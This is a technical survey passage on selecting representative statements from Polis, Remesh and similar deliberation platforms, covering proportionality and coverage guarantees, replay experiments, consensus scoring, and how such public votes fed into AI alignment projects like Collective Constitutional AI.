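- The statement that the model writes has at least a share γ of the supporters that the best one would have.
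- Those supporters may like it up to δ points less.
- The model may overlook statements longer than a share μ of the permitted length.

The guarantee then covers a group only if it is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and its members all rate their assigned statements more than 2β + δ points below the rating they all give to an alternative. If β = 1, γ = 0.8, δ = 0 and μ = 1, and there are five statements of equal length, a group must include at least 25% of the participants instead of 20%, and the shortfall must be more than two points. The process doesn't need to know the size of the errors, and no other process could improve on the term 2β + δ.

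In theory, the guarantee weakens gradually as β grows, but β is the largest error for any participant and any statement, so the average error of 0.93 that Fish and colleagues measured doesn't limit it. If a single prediction can be off by three points, 2β is six, the full width of their scale, and the theorem guarantees nothing. In simulations with 60 artificial participants and random errors, the slates were far better than the theorem guarantees, so the worst case may be too pessimistic.

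The evidence from real opinions is weaker than in the earlier paper because no participants rated the results. Boehmer and colleagues ran their system on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from a Polis discussion in Bowling Green, Kentucky. GPT-4o wrote the statements and, with different instructions, rated them, so anything the model overlooks would affect both the statements and the ratings. In the Bowling Green case, people's assigned statements averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.06 for four other methods. Across the four cases, between 5% and 19% of the sampled alternative statements had enough support to violate Boehmer and colleagues' version of BJR under the system's assignments.

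Fish and colleagues suggest a "trust, but verify" safeguard for important decisions. Participants vote on the finished slate and on one another's statements, and the organiser adopts the slate only if these votes reveal no violation. This requires another round of voting, but each participant needs to rate only a sample of the statements. If each of 1,921 participants rated all five statements on a slate and ten others chosen at random out of 197, every submitted statement would get about 98 ratings from people who had also judged the whole slate. That is enough to estimate the share of people with a common complaint to within about eight percentage points.

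## How well do the methods do on data from real deliberations?

Under the worst-case formulas, the methods need more votes than any discussion can collect. For the Uber discussion, Lindeboom and colleagues calculate that their local search would need about 711 million query sets from every participant to guarantee 95% of the usual approximation ratio. Real opinions may be much easier to summarise than the contrived votes in the proofs, so the methods could work with far fewer answers.

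An adaptive method is hard to test on a finished discussion because it needs people it can still question. Researchers therefore fill every gap in the vote table and treat the completed table as what people really think. They let the method query it in place of a live crowd, then score the resulting slate against the same table. The scores therefore depend partly on the filled-in votes.

### How the researchers filled the gaps

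Two studies replayed Polis discussions in this way.

| | Halpern and colleagues | Lindeboom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Polis discussions | 13 | 18 |
| Other data | one Reddit data set | 100 artificial data sets |
| Participants per Polis discussion | 87 to 1,000 | about 1,000 on average |
| Missing votes | predicted by matrix factorization | all disapprovals |
| Statements removed | those with over 60% approval | those with over 50% approval |
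| Slate size k | 5, 7 and 10 | 8 |
| Measure | proportionality (EJR) | coverage |

(The first study lists sizes for only 12 data sets.) Both teams removed popular statements because a slate that includes them satisfies nearly everyone, whatever else is on it. An organiser who keeps such statements has an easier task than these tests suggest. Lindeboom and colleagues also removed participants who had approved nothing, since no slate can cover them, and this raises the coverage they report.

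Whether the problem is hard depends largely on how missing votes are filled in. Lindeboom and colleagues filled them in as disapprovals, and about 8.9% of the entries in a typical prepared table are approvals. If approvals were independent, eight statements picked at random would cover about 53% of participants. Among the votes people actually cast, 56.3% were approvals, and at that rate eight random statements would cover 99.9%. The researchers chose disapprovals partly because extending the recorded pattern to the missing votes would have left almost no differences between methods to compare.

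Counting missing votes as disapprovals also hides overlap between statements' supporters. Suppose two statements have exactly the same supporters, and Polis shows each statement to a random 18.2% of participants, the average in these data sets. Few people see both, so 82% of the second statement's recorded supporters seem new, although it adds nobody. This probably makes approval voting look better than it is, since its weakness is choosing statements with the same supporters.

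Participants who voted only once are a further problem. In the completed table, a slate can cover them only by including that one statement.

Predicted votes distort the table in a different way, because matrix factorization tends to erase unusual views. If a group's views are missing from the completed table, a test on that table can't show that a method neglects the group.

### Proportional slates from 20 votes per person

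Halpern and colleagues combined 13 discussions and three slate sizes into 39 problems and ran each of them ten times. Every participant answered 20 questions. To judge the slates, the researchers turned their test for extended justified representation (EJR) into a number. It compares 1/k with the largest rise in the proportional approval voting (PAV) score per participant that any further statement would bring:

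certificate ratio = 1 / (k · largest gain from adding one statement)

A ratio above 1 shows that EJR holds. A ratio of 0.75 gives a weaker guarantee, which covers only groups at least a third larger than EJR requires. With ten places, a group would need 13.3% of the participants, instead of 10%, to be sure of one.

The version of adaptive PAV that reuses old votes and asks about promising statements (UCB) reached 1 in 83% of cases and never fell below 0.75. Approval voting fell short of 1 in 38% of cases, sometimes by a wide margin, even though it had every vote in the table. This is the best evidence so far that a good choice of which statements to ask about can matter more than having every vote.

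The basic version, which discards old votes after each swap, often failed because it ran out of participants. In the largest discussion, with 1,719 statements and ten places to fill, a single round with six people per query set needs 1,026 participants, and there were only 1,000.

Neither percentage is a rate of EJR violations, because the test is stricter than EJR itself.

The certificate ratio is also a poor measure of who is left out. In the 100-participant example, only the slate of A and D leaves anyone out, but its ratio of 1.64 is close to the 1.67 for the slate of B and C.

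The tested algorithm also differs slightly from the one with the proof. The proof requires wide margins of error around each estimated gain, and with a few hundred participants these would be too wide to justify any swap. The researchers therefore set the width by hand, after trying several values on artificial data and judging the results by eye. For a discussion with 200 statements and ten places, the proof's margins would be more than 50 times as wide. The 83% result comes from this practical version, which has no guarantee, though the result seems not to depend much on the exact width.

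The test on the two Reddit forums was harder in one respect, because there were 2,135 comments and only 608 voters. Each voter cast 20 votes, an average of fewer than six per comment. Approval voting left many people poorly represented. Its slate of ten had a certificate ratio of only 0.68, even though it used all the votes, including the predicted ones. The UCB version came close to a ratio of 1, and the approvals for its slate were spread across voters much as they were under full-information PAV.

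This result is surprisingly good for only six votes per comment. One likely reason is that many comments in the completed table have nearly the same supporters, so the method can choose any of several dozen comments to represent each group. Matrix factorization tends to produce such tables, and real votes may be less orderly.

### Coverage when every vote is known

Lindeboom and colleagues first ran their methods on the whole completed table. They compared their two coverage methods, greedy selection and local search, with approval voting and a local search for PAV. On the Polis data, the better of their two methods covered 8.6% more participants than PAV and 6.3% more than approval voting. Average coverage was around 80%, so these gains are roughly six and five percentage points.

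As expected, the methods designed to maximise coverage achieve the highest coverage, but the gain is modest. In a discussion with 1,000 participants, using one of them instead of approval voting would give about 50 more people a statement they approve.

The comparison with PAV is less fair than it looks. The PAV search used a setting that, as Halpern and colleagues define it, stops the search as soon as it can certify EJR. With eight places on the slate, it could stop even if 12% of participants approved nothing on the slate but all approved the same omitted statement. Halpern and colleagues let their own full-information search continue until no swap improved the score.

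Part of the 8.6% may therefore come from stopping early rather than from aiming at proportionality. Early stopping could also explain why approval voting covered more people than PAV in some discussions, including those on Uber and Canadian electoral reform.

The first study doesn't report how many participants its proportional Polis slates cover, and the second doesn't report whether its high-coverage Polis slates satisfy EJR. An organiser who cares about both proportionality and coverage therefore can't learn from these tests how much of one they must give up for the other.

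The 100 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 participants and 400 statements, add little. The gains on them were only 0.67% over PAV and 1.3% over approval voting. Lindeboom and colleagues generated the votes with a model that starts from one typical ballot with about 35 approved statements. For each statement, a participant has a 69.3% chance of deciding afresh, and then approves it with a probability of 8.9%. Otherwise, they copy the typical ballot.

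Under this model, about 37% of participants approve each of the 35 typical statements, independently of the others. Any eight of them cover about 97.5% of participants, so approval voting can hardly do badly. The model leaves out what makes choosing a slate difficult, which is camps and statements that share more supporters than chance and popularity would produce. The researchers fitted it to the Polis data using the approval rates of single statements, which can't be used to tell whether the same people support two of them.

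### Fewer answers, and wrong ones

Lindeboom and colleagues tested how much coverage the methods lose with only part of the table. They gave each participant between one and five query sets of 20 statements on average. In some runs, they also flipped each answer with a probability of 10%. They measured coverage as a share of what the same method achieved with complete and correct votes.

| Answers available | Share of full-information coverage |
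|---|---|
| About 20 per participant, all correct | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| The whole table, 10% of answers wrong | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| About 20 per participant, 10% wrong | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| About 100 per participant, 10% wrong | 0.85 to 0.95 |

The results in the first row are much better than expected from the theory. In the Uber discussion, 1,921 participants give 20 answers each, for a total of 38,420 votes. Greedy selection has to spread these votes over 99 query sets, so only about 19 people answer each set. For a statement that would add 10% of the participants, an estimate from 19 people has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the method must often add the wrong statement. It still loses only 5% to 15% of the coverage, so many slates in these tables are nearly as good as the one it would have chosen with complete votes.

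If so many slates are good, a simpler method might also find one. On the Polis data, approval voting with all the votes covers about 94% as many people as the better coverage method does. Local search with 100 answers per participant reached about 95% of its full-information score, so even with that many answers it had little or no lead over approval voting.

Neither Polis study gives approval voting the same number of answers, as a fair comparison would. If the 38,420 Uber votes were spread evenly, each statement would have 195, enough to estimate its popularity to within seven percentage points. For proportional slates, the UCB method beat approval voting even though approval voting had far more votes. But these experiments don't show whether adaptive questions are worth the extra effort for coverage.

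Even the smallest test also requires more votes than people usually cast, and the replay doesn't account for participants who get bored and leave. The average Uber participant cast about ten votes, but one query set requires 20. Five sets would require 100 answers from each participant, many of them repeats because every set includes the current slate.

When the table was otherwise complete, flipping one answer in ten reduced coverage by only 3% to 5%, even though at an approval rate of 8.9% this makes more than half of the recorded approvals false. No questions were repeated, whereas the theory requires 32 repeats per question for the Uber discussion. With around 1,000 participants, random errors largely even out, and the statements with the most supporters still have the most recorded approvals.

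This depends on errors being independent and equally likely for everyone, which is how the researchers generated them. The original Polis votes presumably contain careless answers too, but the experiment treats those as people's real views. It therefore measures the effect of added errors with a known pattern, and can't show how much careless voting has already distorted the data.

Sparse and wrong answers together do more damage than either alone. Lindeboom and colleagues point out that the result is still above the worst-case ratio of 63%. This holds relative to greedy selection or local search on complete votes. But if those methods cover about 80% of participants, keeping 70% to 80% of that coverage leaves 56% to 64% of participants covered. Whether this is at least 63% of the best possible coverage depends on how many participants the best slate covers, which the researchers did not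 calculate. Results also varied considerably between Polis discussions, so an average can hide poor results in some of them.

### Approval voting against a random choice

Hafid and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing several selection methods on six questions about protests. The answers came from samples of the US public on Remesh, with 105 to 307 participants per question and about as many statements. Remesh had predicted the missing votes with a statistical model that also uses the text of the statements, and the researchers counted any predicted probability above 50% as an approval.

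The researchers first checked how well a random slate does. For four of the six questions, five statements picked at random left fewer than 5% of participants without one they approved, so the choice of method hardly matters for coverage there. For the other two questions, a random slate of five left out more than 20%, and they concentrated on these.

On the two harder questions, approval voting represented about as many participants as a random choice of statements, or fewer. This can happen when the most popular statements, which approval voting picks, share many of the same supporters. In the 100-participant example, it picks A and D, which together cover only 60 people because their supporters overlap, while a random pair covers 79 on average.

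Methods based on justified representation (JR) left out the fewest people when the slate was very short. The researchers' own DiverseBJR, which also tries to avoid near-duplicates, usually gained the most on slates of two or three statements. Bridging, which looks for agreement across political groups, found the statements with the broadest agreement. It did better than approval voting but usually worse than the JR methods. On longer slates, a method that only spreads its choices across different voting patterns sometimes represented more people than the JR methods.

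This last result probably arises because the JR methods first add statements that reach large unrepresented groups and, once no such group remains, fill the other places largely at random. Revel and colleagues had already found that one or two statements are usually enough to satisfy JR. A larger slate therefore contains more statements chosen largely at random, while the rival method still selects each statement by its own criterion.

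DiverseBJR beat the other methods in the study, but the study didn't include plain greedy selection by coverage, the most relevant competitor on the main measure. Greedy selection starts in the same way as the JR method. Like DiverseBJR, it then keeps choosing deliberately, in its case by looking for people who don't yet support any statement on the slate.

The measure of redundancy also needs caution, because it can count unrelated statements as near-duplicates. Hafid and colleagues treat two statements as near-duplicates if at most 80% of participants vote differently on them. If two statements have 50% support each and support for one is independent of support for the other, half of the participants vote differently on them, so they count as near-duplicates. Two statements with 70% support each can differ for at most 60% of participants, so they always count, even if one is about policing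 and the other about permits. At this threshold, a slate scores well mainly by including statements that opposite camps support. The researchers also tried other thresholds, but used this one for their main results.

Because some of the Remesh votes were predicted, Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison with complete votes from the 2024 "Habermas Machine" study, in which an AI system helped small groups of UK residents find common ground. The data cover 174 groups of five people, each of whom wrote one statement and voted on the others'. The JR methods again gained most from the second place onwards. Approval voting did best when there was only one place, which the researchers call unexpected.

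When there is only one place, no method can beat approval voting on coverage, because coverage then equals the number of approvals. The JR methods do worse because a group must include all five people to claim the only place. If no statement has unanimous support, these methods choose at random. The replication shows that the main pattern is not just a product of predicted votes. But five statements hardly need summarising, as the researchers say, so it can't show how well the methods would work with hundreds.

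They also gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, the statements without any votes and asked it for a representative selection. It sometimes returned fewer statements than requested, so they left it out of the main comparison.

### When people see the slate before they vote

In all these tests, the methods choose a slate once, after the discussion. In a deliberative poll, people consider arguments for and against a proposal before they decide, and someone has to choose those arguments while new ones are still arriving. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) simulated this process about 17,000 times with artificial voters and two propositions.

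Their selection rule is simple enough that any participant can recalculate the scores. An argument's score is the number of voters who endorsed it, plus half the number of endorsements for each argument it rebuts or reinforces. The main measure is also a kind of coverage, but it counts reasons instead of people. It is the share of all reasons submitted so far that appear on the slate a voter sees.

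By this measure, the rule fell about 3.5 percentage points short of a greedy method that knows which reasons each argument contains. Syed and colleagues treat the greedy result as a ceiling for every possible method, including commercial ranking systems with hidden rules. This claim is slightly too strong, because greedy selection is only guaranteed to reach about 63% of the best possible coverage. It often comes much closer, but a better method could still exist.

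Timing mattered more than the selection rule. Early voters missed arguments that nobody had written yet, which caused a loss of about 16 percentage points, more than four times the gap to the greedy method. No selection rule can recover that loss, so an organiser who wants voters to see the full range of reasons might gain more by collecting arguments before opening the vote than by improving the rule.

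When every artificial author gave proper reasons, the rule covered no more reasons than a random slate. One of the researchers' examples, about extending a night-bus network, shows why. Five supporting arguments contain five different reasons in total, but no pair contains more than three. The rule picks a pair with three reasons, and a random pair has 2.3 on average, so even the best choice gains little over a random one.

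The rule's advantage appeared when some submissions contained no reasons, because endorsements then helped filter them out. The size of the advantage depends on how many such submissions real people would write, and in a simulation that number is an assumption. The rule's slates also had 3.3 times as many endorsements as random slates, but this is nearly automatic because the rule ranks by endorsements.

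The simulated attacks are more informative. When a coordinated group flooded the discussion with arguments that all gave the same reason, average coverage of reasons fell from 81% to 34%. Adjusting the weight of links between arguments for the number of different authors behind them kept coverage at 44%, but voters would still miss most of the reasons. The Polis replays contain no such attack, so their good results apply only to participants who answer honestly. Syed and colleagues make no claim about how large these effects would be among real voters.

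### Asking the participants

None of these four studies measured whether people felt a slate represented them. The closest evidence is the survey in which people rated Fish and colleagues' slate on abortion, but a language model wrote the statements in it. Hafid and colleagues describe their results as offline and suggest using the methods in a live discussion as a next step.

An organiser could run a first test without changing how the platform chooses questions. After a discussion, they could compute one slate of eight statements by approval voting and another by greedy selection, then ask a fresh random sample of participants to vote on all of them. Each person would vote on at most 16 statements, and there would be no missing votes to estimate. If 10% of people are covered only by one slate and 5% only by the other, a sample of about 470 would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.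 The same people could also say whether either slate omits a view they care about, including a view that nobody submitted, which even a complete vote table can't show.

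## How do deliberation platforms and AI alignment projects choose statements?

Polis uses earlier votes to choose which statements participants vote on next. It chooses them to map opinions and find agreement, so they differ from the statements that greedy selection or PAV would need votes on. Polis then produces several ranked lists, and the organiser makes the final selection by choosing a list and deciding where to cut it off.

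### What a Polis participant sees

When a participant is ready for another statement, Polis draws one at random, but some statements have a much better chance than others. Small and colleagues give each statement the weight

weight = [P(agree) · (1 − P(pass)) · (1 + E) · (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here N is the number of votes the statement has received. P(agree) is the number of "agree" votes plus one, divided by N + 2, and P(pass) works the same way, so both start at one half. E measures how far from the centre of the opinion map someone would stand who had voted only on this statement. The chance of drawing a statement is proportional to its weight. With E set to zero, the formula gives these weights:

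| Votes so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| None | 5.06 |
| 8 agree, 2 disagree | 4.25 |
| 40 agree, 10 disagree | 0.61 |
| 10 agree, 40 disagree | 0.044 |
| 10 agree, 40 pass | 0.002 |

A new statement starts with about eight times the weight of one that 40 out of 50 voters support. This advantage shrinks quickly, because the last factor falls from 9 to 3 after ten votes and to 1.25 after 25. After that, the weight depends heavily on approval, and a statement with 80% support has 14 times the weight of one with 20%. Yet the less popular statement may be the only one its supporters approve, which would make it important for coverage.

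Passes lower the weight further. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that many passes suggest a statement is unclear, irrelevant or unfocused, and that people may also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language. If ten specialists agree with a statement and 40 other people pass, Polis gives it about 1/300 of the weight of the popular statement in the table.

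The factor for E is meant to favour statements that help place people on the map. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) noticed in *The Structure of Bridging* that Polis's source code calculates it differently from the published paper on Polis. The calculation in the Polis paper uses a hypothetical participant who agrees with the statement, while the code, as they read it, uses one who disagrees.

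This could make a large difference. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1, a statement with 80% agreement has an average of 0.6. A single "agree" is 0.4 from that average and a single "disagree" is 1.6 from it. For a statement with 20% agreement, these distances are reversed. If E equalled these distances, Polis would show the popular statement about four times as often as the unpopular one under the paper's version, and 48 times as often under the code's version.

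Greedy selection needs votes from the same people on a new candidate and on every statement already chosen. Routing like this collects such votes only by chance, because Polis has no slate while people are voting.

According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any statement that moderators accept may appear to any participant at any time. This meets one condition for correcting uneven exposure afterwards. If the platform also recorded each statement's chance of being shown at each draw, an organiser could use those chances to weight the votes.

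Small and colleagues report that Polis had no such routing in 2015, so they advised moderators to limit the number of statements more strictly. The formula therefore can't have caused the uneven votes in the Uber discussion, which took place that year.

### How Polis forms and describes groups

To divide participants into groups, Polis counts "agree" as 1, "pass" as 0 and "disagree" as −1. It replaces each missing vote with the statement's average and leaves out people with fewer than seven votes. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, to place everyone else on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together.

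Someone with few votes would end up near the centre, because most of their entries are averages. Polis therefore moves each person outwards by a factor of √(number of statements / number of votes cast), which is about 3.1 for ten votes on 98 statements. Small and colleagues acknowledge that routing undermines this correction. Polis tends to show divisive statements first, so a person's first few votes reveal more about their position than the formula assumes.

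A method called k-means then sorts the people on the map into groups, placing each person in the group whose centre is nearest. Polis tries two to five groups and scores each number by how compact and clearly separated the groups are. To keep the display steady, it switches to a new number only after that number has scored best four times in a row.

In the Uber discussion, this produced a group for Uber and a group against it. The horizontal axis of the map captured 22% of the variation in the votes and the vertical axis 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70%. Some of that variation was presumably chance, but some would also have come from smaller disagreements. Nearly 700 of the 1,921 participants cast too few votes to influence the groups.

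Grossi questions whether these standard methods suit a democratic process. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means minimises the total squared distance from people to their group's centre, so a few people can end up far from the centre of the group meant to describe them. He suggests looking at clustering methods with fairness conditions, but no one has yet worked these out for deliberation platforms.

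After grouping voters, Polis looks for statements that set each group apart. Suppose 60 members of a group voted on a statement and 54 agreed, while 19 of 100 voters outside the group agreed. Polis adds one to each number of agreements and two to each number of votes, which gives agreement rates of 0.89 and 0.20, a ratio of 4.5. It then multiplies this ratio by a statistic that measures how unlikely the difference is to be due to chance. With the usual test for two proportions, that statistic is about 8.7, so the statement scores about 39.

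A statement can have a higher ratio and still represent few members of the group. If 18 of the group's 60 voters and five of the 100 outsiders agree, the ratio is 5.2, although 70% of the group's voters don't agree. The test for chance brings the statement's score down to 23, so it would rank below the first statement, but it could still appear if the group had no better statements.

When no statement stands out for a group's agreement, Polis picks one that the group is unusually likely to reject. This can describe the group well, since its members may have little in common besides what they dislike. But a statement that everyone in a group rejects covers no one in that group.

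### The consensus score

The second list ranks statements by how well they do in every group. Small and colleagues call the score group-aware consensus:

consensus = the product of P(agree) over all groups

In the 100-participant example, the two groups could be the 50 supporters of B and the 50 supporters of C. Statement A has 30 supporters in each group, so its score is (31/52)² = 0.36. D has 28 in one group and 27 in the other, which gives 0.30. B and C each score 0.02, because each is supported by everyone in one group and no one in the other. A and D therefore rank first, although 40 participants support neither.

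Apart from the small adjustment for few votes, a statement's score is a lower bound on its approval rate in every group, because a product of approval rates can't be higher than any one of them. A score of 0.36 therefore means that at least 36% of every group approves the statement, so any slate that includes it covers at least 36% of participants.

Polis's scoring doesn't guarantee that people who reject the top statement will approve any of the selected statements. Suppose 75 of 100 participants approve P, Q, R and T, the other 25 approve only S, and k = 4 statements are selected. Even if Polis identifies the two groups perfectly, P, Q, R and T each score 0.037 and S scores 0.013, so the selection includes nothing the 25 approve.

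| Rule | Slate | Participants with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus score | P, Q, R, T | 25 |
| Greedy coverage | P, S and any two others | 0 |
| PAV | S and three of the other four | 0 |

The first slate violates justified representation because the 25 supporters of S are exactly a quarter of the participants and agree on a statement. The list of each group's typical statements would include S, and an organiser who combined the two lists would represent everyone in this example. But Halpern and colleagues point out that Polis's procedure for representing groups has no general guarantee either.

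Scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement with 70% support in every group scores 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. An organiser who keeps every statement above a fixed score would therefore keep fewer if Polis divided the same people into more groups.

Even with complete votes, a broadly popular option can score poorly because of how voters are divided into groups. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis score to approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, with 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, was approved by 47% of voters but ranked 11th. Arlette Laguiller, approved by 43%, ranked first.

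They also hid part of the ballots from this election and the one in 2002, then checked whether each score still produced the same ranking. When fewer than half of the votes were visible, the Polis ranking became noticeably less reliable. With simulated Polis routing and very few votes, it tended to run opposite to the ranking from complete ballots. Two scores that don't use a single division into groups remained stable.

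Part of this failure probably comes from using elections with so few candidates. In the median Polis data set, participants cast 15.5% of the possible votes. At that rate, a voter facing 12 candidates has fewer than two votes on average, and only about two of the 2,836 voters would have the seven votes that Polis requires to place someone on its map. In a discussion with 200 statements, the same rate gives 31 votes per person. The experiment shows that the Polis method fails when few people qualify for the map, but it is weaker evidence about large discussions.

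### Remesh

On Remesh, each participant writes an answer to a question and votes on a few answers by others. According to Hafid and colleagues, the platform predicts the missing votes from patterns in the existing votes and a language model's numerical representations of the text. It then ranks statements by each statement's lowest approval rate in any group.

The organiser usually chooses the groups, such as political parties or the two sides of a conflict. This avoids Polis's problem with unstable groups, but the organiser has to know in advance which divisions matter and ask participants which group they belong to.

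The choice of groups can reverse the result. In the 100-participant example, A and D come first when the groups are the supporters of B and the supporters of C. Suppose we group participants by where they live, with the 55 supporters of D in a city and the other 45 participants in the countryside. A has 100% support in the city but only 11% in the countryside, where D has none. B and C each have about 49% in their weaker group. The same votes now put B and C first, and every participant supports at least one of them.

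Remesh's minimum and Polis's product can also give different results when applied to the same groups. Blair and colleagues give an example with groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 people approve.

| Supporters in the group of 70 | Supporters in the group of 30 | Polis score | Remesh score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Remesh ranks the first case higher because both groups have the same approval rate. Polis ranks the second higher because the product is highest when each group supplies the same number of supporters, which creates the most pairs of supporters from opposite groups. The difference matters most for small minorities. Under the Polis score, a statement that 30 people in the minority all approve can win even if more than half the majority opposes it.

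If the predicted votes are right, the minimum, like the product, sets a lower limit on a single statement's coverage. Neither sets a lower limit on how many people the next statement adds.

### Collective Constitutional AI

A list of statements from a deliberation normally goes to a meeting or a ministry. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project used such a list to train a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how they used Polis to ask about 1,000 US adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample was meant to resemble the US population in age, gender, income and region.

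Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The average participant voted on 34 statements, about 3% of those submitted. The organisers removed many statements, for instance because they were duplicates or off topic, which made the remaining table of votes less sparse. If 300 statements had remained and votes had been spread evenly, about 12 people would have voted on both statements in any pair.

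Polis found two groups, and the organisers used the consensus score to decide which statements to keep. They then merged similar ideas and edited the result into a set of principles. Participants decided which statements had support, but the organisers chose the opening statements, the rules for removing submissions, the minimum score and the final wording.

The chosen statements became a "constitution" for Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI. In this method, a model compares possible answers using a written principle, and its judgements serve as training data. The organisers would turn a participant's statement of the form "The AI should do X" into an instruction of the form "Choose the answer that best does X".

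Collective Constitutional AI compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on principles Anthropic had written. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas. The models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics and in ratings of how helpful and harmless their answers were. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the matter in a positive way where the other model refused to answer.

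These results show that developers can train a working model on principles from a public vote, but not whether the consensus score chose the right ones. The two models' principles had different authors, topics and wording, so the selection rule could account for all, some or none of the difference between the models.

The rule did affect which disagreements reached the model. The statement that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights was left out because opinion on it was divided. Greedy coverage might have included both that statement and one for the opposite view. A reader of a report could learn from both, but a model given both as instructions would have to follow contradictory rules. The case for a consensus score is therefore stronger in training than in summarizing a discussion.

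Proportionality also means something different in AI training, because the number of principles about an idea affects how often training uses it. In Anthropic's original description of Constitutional AI, the program picks a principle at random for each comparison. If ten of 50 principles concern honesty, about a fifth of the comparisons use a principle about honesty. Two near-duplicates, which would only waste a place in a report, can therefore double an idea's weight in training. PAV would at least tie this weight to the number of supporters. Under the consensus score, it depends on how many well-supported versions people happen to write and how many of these the organisers merge.

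### OpenAI's survey and a division of labour

In 2025, OpenAI sought public views on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective Alignment* reports that more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to questions that involve value judgements and explained their rankings. They didn't vote on one another's statements, so there was no vote table to choose a slate from.

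OpenAI instead compared the participants' rankings with what the Model Spec would recommend. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, the company drew up possible changes based on the participants' reasons, and its staff chose some of them to add to the document.

This method can find problems that short statements miss, because people often discover what they think of a rule when they see the answer it leads to. But it gives them less control over the outcome. Participants in the Polis project could see which statements others supported and compare them with the published constitution. In OpenAI's process, much more depends on how the company interprets a ranking and turns it into a rule, and none of the guarantees for slates apply to that step.

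In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), Konya and colleagues asked members of the US public what a model should try to achieve when people ask it about mental health. They used the public's votes to choose objectives with a bridging score, which Hafid and colleagues identify as the lowest approval rate across groups. Mental health experts then wrote rules for meeting those objectives, and a model used the rules to judge answers.

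At least 96% of the public supported the chosen objectives, with a margin of error of two percentage points. With support that high, coverage is hardly a problem, since a single objective represents nearly everyone. The rules, which the experts decided, are probably more controversial, because people who share an aim can disagree about how to achieve it.

### Would another rule have chosen differently?

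There appears to be no published study that applies greedy coverage or PAV to the votes from one of these AI projects and trains a second model on the result. Applying either method to the Collective Constitutional AI votes would be fairly easy, because the organisers released their data. Anyone could then compare the new list of statements with the original before deciding whether training another model is worthwhile.

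Small differences between lists would mean little in such a comparison. With only a dozen people per pair of statements, a marginal gain would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points. The comparison should also start with participants' original statements, because the organisers' merging and rewriting may have changed more than the choice of rule would.

The closest available evidence comes from a Polis discussion about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, in which 339 participants cast 15.7% of the possible votes on 54 statements. Blair and colleagues ranked the statements by Polis's consensus score and by two scores of their own, and the top statement was different under each score.

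| Score | Main point of the top statement | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Polis consensus | Customers will have to pay more and may spend less | 59% |
| Average minimum | No business should pay less than a livable wage | 63% |
| Pairwise disagreement | The measure is a good if imperfect start against inequality | 72% |

An AI developer or city council that read only the top statement would see a warning about prices under the first score and support for higher wages under the other two. Nobody can tell from these votes which summary is correct. Polis's routing and people's own choices affected which votes are missing, so Blair and colleagues treat the comparison as a description, not a test.

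Both scores average over many ways of grouping participants instead of relying on one. Each statement divides participants into those who approve it and those who don't, and a statement's score is the average, over all these divisions, of how well it does on both sides. The average minimum uses the lower of the two approval rates, as Remesh does. Pairwise disagreement multiplies the number of the statement's supporters on one side by the number on the other, which amounts to counting how often each pair of its supporters disagree about other statements.

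Both scores can provably be estimated from incomplete votes, and the number of participants needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of statements, but the constants are again very large. For 197 statements, each with 15% to 85% support, and people voting on 15% of them, the formula for pairwise disagreement gives about 2.2 billion participants for an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk of failure. As with the adaptive methods, the scores do much better in experiments than the formula suggests.

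Changing how a platform scores bridging doesn't solve the problem of overlap. In the 100-participant example, scoring by pairwise disagreement gives A 0.21, D 0.15, and B and C 0.12 each, so the platform again selects A and D. The score measures differences among each statement's supporters, but not whether the selected statements have the same supporters.

### What stands in the way of adaptive selection

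Some platforms can't let an adaptive method control which statements each person sees. Grossi distinguishes systems that show different statements to different people, such as Polis, from systems that show everyone the same ranking. On the second kind, which includes the decision-making platform LiquidFeedback, people choose what to read. Such a platform can move a statement up the list, but it can't ensure that the same person judges it together with the current slate.

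Polis participants have limited time to vote. If the average participant in the Uber conversation used their first eight votes on the current slate, they would have only two or three left for new candidates. Returning participants would also see the same popular statements repeatedly unless the platform remembered their answers.

An organiser could start with a smaller change, running Polis as usual for most of a discussion and then using the votes to pick perhaps 30 promising statements, including some from each group. In the final days, every new participant would see a random selection of these. If 300 participants each answered 20, about 131 people would vote on both statements in any pair, compared with about five in the Uber discussion. The drawback is that a minority statement would have to get through the first stage, where Polis's weights put it at a disadvantage.

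#### Statements that arrive late

The boost for new statements helps them get about their first 25 votes, after which they have to compete without it. If half of those 25 voters agree with a statement, its true approval rate could still be anywhere between about 30% and 70%.

Small and colleagues propose a daily email that tells participants about new statements. This might bring people back, but those who return are likely to be the most committed, so their votes wouldn't represent the people who stayed away. A deadline for new statements followed by a voting period treats statements more equally. A platform could also reserve some of each participant's questions for statements with few votes, and mark any that never reach a minimum number of votes as untested instead of ranking them low.

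#### Near-duplicates

As a discussion grows, participants become more likely to repeat what others have already said, and when votes are sparse, it can be hard to see that two copies have the same supporters. Duplicates also skew scores that average over all statements, because a topic with ten copies counts ten times among the divisions used to judge a statement.

Polis relies on moderators to remove repetition. Before any scoring, moderators of the Uber discussion removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or already covered, which left 98 of nearly 200.

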